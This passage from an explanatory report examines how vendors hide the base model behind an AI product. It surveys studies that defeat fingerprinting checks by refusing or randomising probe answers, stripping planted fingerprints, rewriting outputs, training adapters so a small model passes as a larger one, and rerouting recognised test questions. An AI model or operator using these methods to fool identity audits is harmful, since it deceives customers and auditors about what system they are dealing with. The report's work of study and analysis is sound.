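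Replying to certain kinds of question with either a fixed sentence or random answers cut LLMmap's accuracy by more than half. Random answers worked better because they gave the classifier false evidence instead of only removing evidence. But accuracy returned to about its original level when the researchers replaced the blocked kinds of question with others.

They also tried sets of 30 ordinary requests taken at random from a public collection, such as rewriting a sentence or summarizing a paragraph. A classifier trained on the answers reached 90% accuracy. A general assistant can't refuse such requests without becoming useless, but Clausewright can refuse nearly all of them with little harm to its product, because its customers only want help with contracts. An investigator would then have to ask about contracts too, as AdaptPrint does.

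Inputs that researchers compute from a model's weights are much easier to block. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) attacked ten methods that a developer might use to prove that someone else is hosting its model. They acted as a dishonest host that has the weights and knows the method, but not the secret questions. They tested Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with about 1 billion and 8 billion weights. The table shows how often the attacks stopped the developer's questions from producing the expected evidence.

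| Kind of fingerprint | Methods attacked | Questions that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Secret questions and answers trained into the model | 6 | 94% to 100% |
| Computed inputs that look meaningless | 3 | 100% |
| A statistical watermark in the answers | 1 | 65% |

The attacks did little harm to the model's performance. In one case study, the host defeated every planted answer, and the model lost less than 5% of its average accuracy on four standard tests.

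The second row matters most for existing open models because it includes ProFLingo, whose questions do not have to be planted before release. A small language model could almost perfectly distinguish 128 fingerprint inputs from another method in this row from real chat messages. ProFLingo's results on Llama 2 and its derivatives therefore apply to a vendor that does not inspect its traffic. The inputs that Hu and colleagues compute may also be easy to detect, though Nasery and colleagues did not test them.

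The watermark was harder to defeat, and this approach did better in other tests. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) describes a fingerprint of this kind that its developers detected every time in three models, even after fine-tuning or after another model had paraphrased the answers. Nasery and colleagues used a different attack, inferring part of the watermark from the model's own probabilities. But only the base model's developer can add a watermark, and only before publishing the weights.

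Plain-language questions do not stand out in this way. Nasery and colleagues criticize methods that classify a model's ordinary answers, because many can only choose from a fixed list of models, but they did not try to defeat these methods.

The vendor can also change the answers instead of screening the questions. *Attacks and Defenses Against LLM Fingerprinting* (2025) studies a defence in which a second model rewrites each answer to remove clues to its source while keeping its meaning. Running the second model adds delay and cost. Nasery and colleagues point out that a good rewrite needs a second model about as capable as the first, and a company that had one would have little need to hide the first. For Clausewright, a small change of wording could also alter the meaning of a contract clause.

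Rewriting should work best against tests of style. If it preserves meaning, it also preserves the option a model picks in a multiple-choice question, or the wrong number it gives for an obscure fact. STEMMA and the methods that use obscure facts should therefore still work, although their developers have not tested them against a rewriting service.

### Training the model to pass as another

A vendor can also train a model to look like a different one. In *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"*, Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) studied a provider that sells a large model but secretly runs a small one. They trained an adapter for the small model to pass a customer's identity check. The provider knew the kind of questions the check used and how it judged the answers, but not the exact questions.

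They used three checks: LLMmap, a classifier trained on ordinary chat answers, and Gao and colleagues' equality test. The table shows how often the small model passed as the large one on each check, before and after the training.

| Small model posing as a large one | LLMmap | Chat classifier | Equality test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B as Gemma 1.1 7B | 12% → 95% | 7% → 59% | 7% → 23% |
| Qwen2 1.5B as Qwen2 7B | 4% → 76% | 7% → 71% | 33% → 40% |
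| Phi-3-mini as Phi-3-medium | 6% → 80% | 29% → 64% | 43% → 60% |
| Gemma 1.1 2B as Qwen2 7B | 0% → 0% | 1% → 95% | 0% → 33% |
| Qwen2 1.5B as Gemma 1.1 7B | 0% → 6% | 1% → 97% | 0% → 7% |

In the three tests within a family, the small models lost almost none of their ability, with no score on the three standard benchmarks falling by more than 2.4 points. LLMmap accepted the real Gemma 7B as Gemma 7B 92% of the time, and it accepted the disguised Gemma 2B as Gemma 7B slightly more often.

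Passing as a model from another family was much harder against LLMmap. Clausewright's vendor would have to do this to make its Qwen derivative look like a Llama. The chat classifier, by contrast, was easier to fool across families. It only had to distinguish two models, so it may have relied on obvious differences in style that the adapter could easily copy.

Hiding a base is also easier than impersonating another model, because the vendor succeeds if the test returns any answer other than Qwen. The 0% and 6% therefore don't show that LLMmap still recognized the small models as themselves, and the study does not report how often it did.

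Zhang, Li and Wang explain why a small adapter can be enough by analysing a single matrix. Let R be the difference between the large model's matrix and the small model's. An adapter of rank r can correct this difference in only r directions. Let λ₁, λ₂ and so on, from largest to smallest, measure how much the test questions vary in each direction. With the best possible adapter, the average squared error on those questions is at most

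‖R‖² × (λᵣ₊₁ + λᵣ₊₂ + …),

where ‖R‖ is the most that R can stretch any input. If the questions are much alike, they vary in only a few directions, so the sum is small and the adapter can imitate the large model well. Varied questions allow a larger error. The analysis also shows that when the two matrices differ enough in rank, no small adapter can make them agree on every possible input. It covers one matrix and not a whole language model, but it suggests that a test is safer with a wide range of questions.

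The experiments give some support to this. When the researchers trained a model to fool the chat classifier and the equality test, LLMmap accepted it only 0% to 20% of the time. They report signs that training against two checks carried over to a third, but in their examples it did not. Models trained against LLMmap and the chat classifier passed the equality test 23% of the time for Qwen2 and 43% for Phi-3, compared with 33% and 43% for the untrained models. An investigator who uses a test that the vendor did not prepare for still has a good chance of identifying the base.

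The study also tried disguising the small model without changing it, by recognizing the test questions and sending them to the genuine large model. Within a family, this got the small model past LLMmap 35% to 70% of the time. It had no effect on the chat classifier, whose questions were too varied to recognize. Parikh names this rerouting as an untested risk to one-word questions and suggests that a tester could keep some questions secret and change them from time to time.

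All the models in the spoofing study date from 2024 and have 14 billion weights or fewer. The results may not hold for much larger models.

### Replacing the tokenizer and retraining heavily

Replacing the tokenizer removes the evidence from token counts, special markers and glitch tokens, but the vendor must then retrain the model to read and write the new tokens. Zhang and Goldstein used up to 12 billion tokens of text for this. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so training Clausewright's 14 billion weights on 12 billion tokens would take about 10²¹ operations. That would take about a month on one high-end graphics processor and probably cost a few thousand dollars. A trillion-weight base would cost far more.

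The vendor would also have to restore whatever quality the model lost, which may be harder than supplying the computing power and might take more than 12 billion tokens. Someone with the weights could still identify the base, since Zhang and Goldstein's test detected it after the full 12 billion tokens. The experiment compared only weights, so it doesn't show whether the model's answers still resembled Qwen's.

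Heavy further training is the most expensive measure and the only one that changes most of the behaviour an outsider can see. Pasquini and colleagues expect it to break the link between a derivative and its base, because its purpose is to change behaviour. In Jin and colleagues' test, however, intensive fine-tuning removed most of the planted answers but never all of them. But NVIDIA's Nemotron gave short answers more like Qwen's than like those of its Llama base. For Composer 2, Cursor used about three times as much computing power as went into training the base, which few vendors could afford.

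The simpler measures hide which base a vendor used, but they don't make the deployed model less similar to it. An attacker who guesses Clausewright's base, or tries every popular model, can still use that base as a surrogate. Heavy training might make the surrogate both harder to find and less useful. Tan and colleagues saw little effect from longer or stronger fine-tuning, but they did not test training at Cursor's scale.

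### Is full concealment possible?

Pasquini and colleagues argue that no practical defence is likely to hide a model completely while keeping it useful. They compare language models with operating systems, which outsiders can identify from incidental details such as the order of certain fields in network messages. Makers of operating systems could agree on a standard order without changing what their products do. Language models have no comparable incidental details to standardise, because the answers that identify a model are also the product.

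This argument holds up well for models that an investigator has tested before. LLMmap worked with ordinary requests, and in Parikh's tests, asking more questions largely offset the effect of system prompts. The spoofing results weaken the argument, because a small adapter changed the answers a test examined while leaving standard test scores nearly the same. A vendor can therefore change the behaviour that identifies a model without making the model much less useful, at least for a limited set of questions. The investigator's main protection is that the vendor doesn't know which questions will come next.

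The argument is weaker still for a hidden base. Clausewright's vendor has to keep its own product useful, but it doesn't have to preserve Qwen's behaviour. Training that improved the model's work on contracts could also hide the base by changing its other answers. Text-only tests often fail even when nobody is hiding anything, as SetPrint did on 60% of the related pairs in LeaFBench. A vendor that fine-tunes lightly and adds a system prompt should still expect a patient investigator to find the base. A vendor that can afford heavy training and doesn't release the weights can probably hide the base from anyone who sees only text.

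### What licences require

Whether a vendor may keep its base secret depends first on the licence. The table gives the rules for four possible bases.

| Base | When a hosted product must name it | What it must show |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | Above 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue | "Kimi K2.5" on the user interface |
| Llama 3.1 and later Llama models | Always | "Built with Llama", and a model name that begins with "Llama" |
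| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Always | "Built with Qwen" or "Improved using Qwen" in the documentation |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | Never | Nothing |

Clausewright's base is released under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, whose conditions apply to people who pass on copies. Clausewright's maker only answers requests over the internet, so it passes on no copies and can lawfully keep the base secret. If it sold an offline version, it would have to include the licence and keep the existing copyright notices, which could reveal the base. If it had chosen the 72-billion-weight model from the same family, that model's licence would have required it to name Qwen.

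The Llama and Qwen2.5-72B licences also cover models that a company trains on the original model's outputs, so under these licences it may not matter whether a product was built from the original's weights or only distilled from it.

Moonshot's rule, introduced with Kimi K2 in July 2025 (Willison 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), is narrower but less clear. It applies when a company uses the model or a derivative "for" a large commercial product. In *A new kind of badgeware license?*, Duan (2025) asks whether that includes using Kimi only to clean the data for another model, what counts as a derivative work, and how to count monthly users when the licence allows sublicensing. An API product may also have no user interface on which to display the name. Clausewright would have to earn $240 million a year or attract a very large number of users for the rule to matter.

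A private agreement can replace the public terms. Cursor used Kimi K2.5 under a commercial partnership, so its initial silence was not necessarily a breach. Moonshot changed its licence for Kimi K3, so the K2.5 rule doesn't determine what Harvey had to disclose about Tenet.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act does not give customers a general right to know which model a product was built on. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose AI models to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, and publish a summary of the training data.

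A company that modifies another developer's model can become a provider itself, with duties that cover only the modification. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, this normally happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The Commission's template for the public summary and the documentation form in the EU's voluntary code of practice both call for such a company to name the model it modified.

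By that measure, Cursor's training of Composer 2 was about nine times the threshold. If Cursor offers the model in the EU, it would probably have to name Kimi K2.5 in its summary. Clausewright's light fine-tune would fall far below the threshold. Harvey trained an adapter for Tenet on about 150 graphics processors over two months, which would very probably fall far below it too. The Act thus requires more disclosure from companies that train heavily, which makes the base harder to identify with outside tests, than from companies that tune lightly.

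Makers of high-risk systems under the Act must also document any pretrained models they used, but this documentation goes to the authorities, not the public. Reviewing commercial contracts for a private company is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

### Why some vendors name the base anyway

Political pressure gives American companies a reason to keep quiet about Chinese bases. In April 2026, two House committees wrote to Airbnb to ask about its use of Chinese models, according to *Harvey's Kimi K3 move signals growing traction among US businesses* (Chen, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. A company that had said nothing about its models might have avoided the letter. In May, Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, defended the company's use of Qwen, calling it "fast and cheap".

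Some companies have chosen to disclose their bases anyway. Cursor promised to do so for its next model, and Writer named GLM-5.2 as the base of Palmyra x6, though it has not named one for Palmyra X5. In its announcement, Harvey named Kimi K3 as the base of Tenet, GLM-5.2 as the base for its document review and pre-merger investigation tools, and Qwen3.8-27B as the base for a model that learns a law firm's past work. It did this even though, as The Next Web notes, OpenAI is one of its backers and Tenet is meant to replace OpenAI's models in Harvey's product.

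Naming Kimi K3 as the base let Harvey compare Tenet with it directly and show how much its own training had added. The disclosure also saves an attacker the work of identifying the base. But K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, so getting the hardware to run it as a surrogate may be harder than identifying it.
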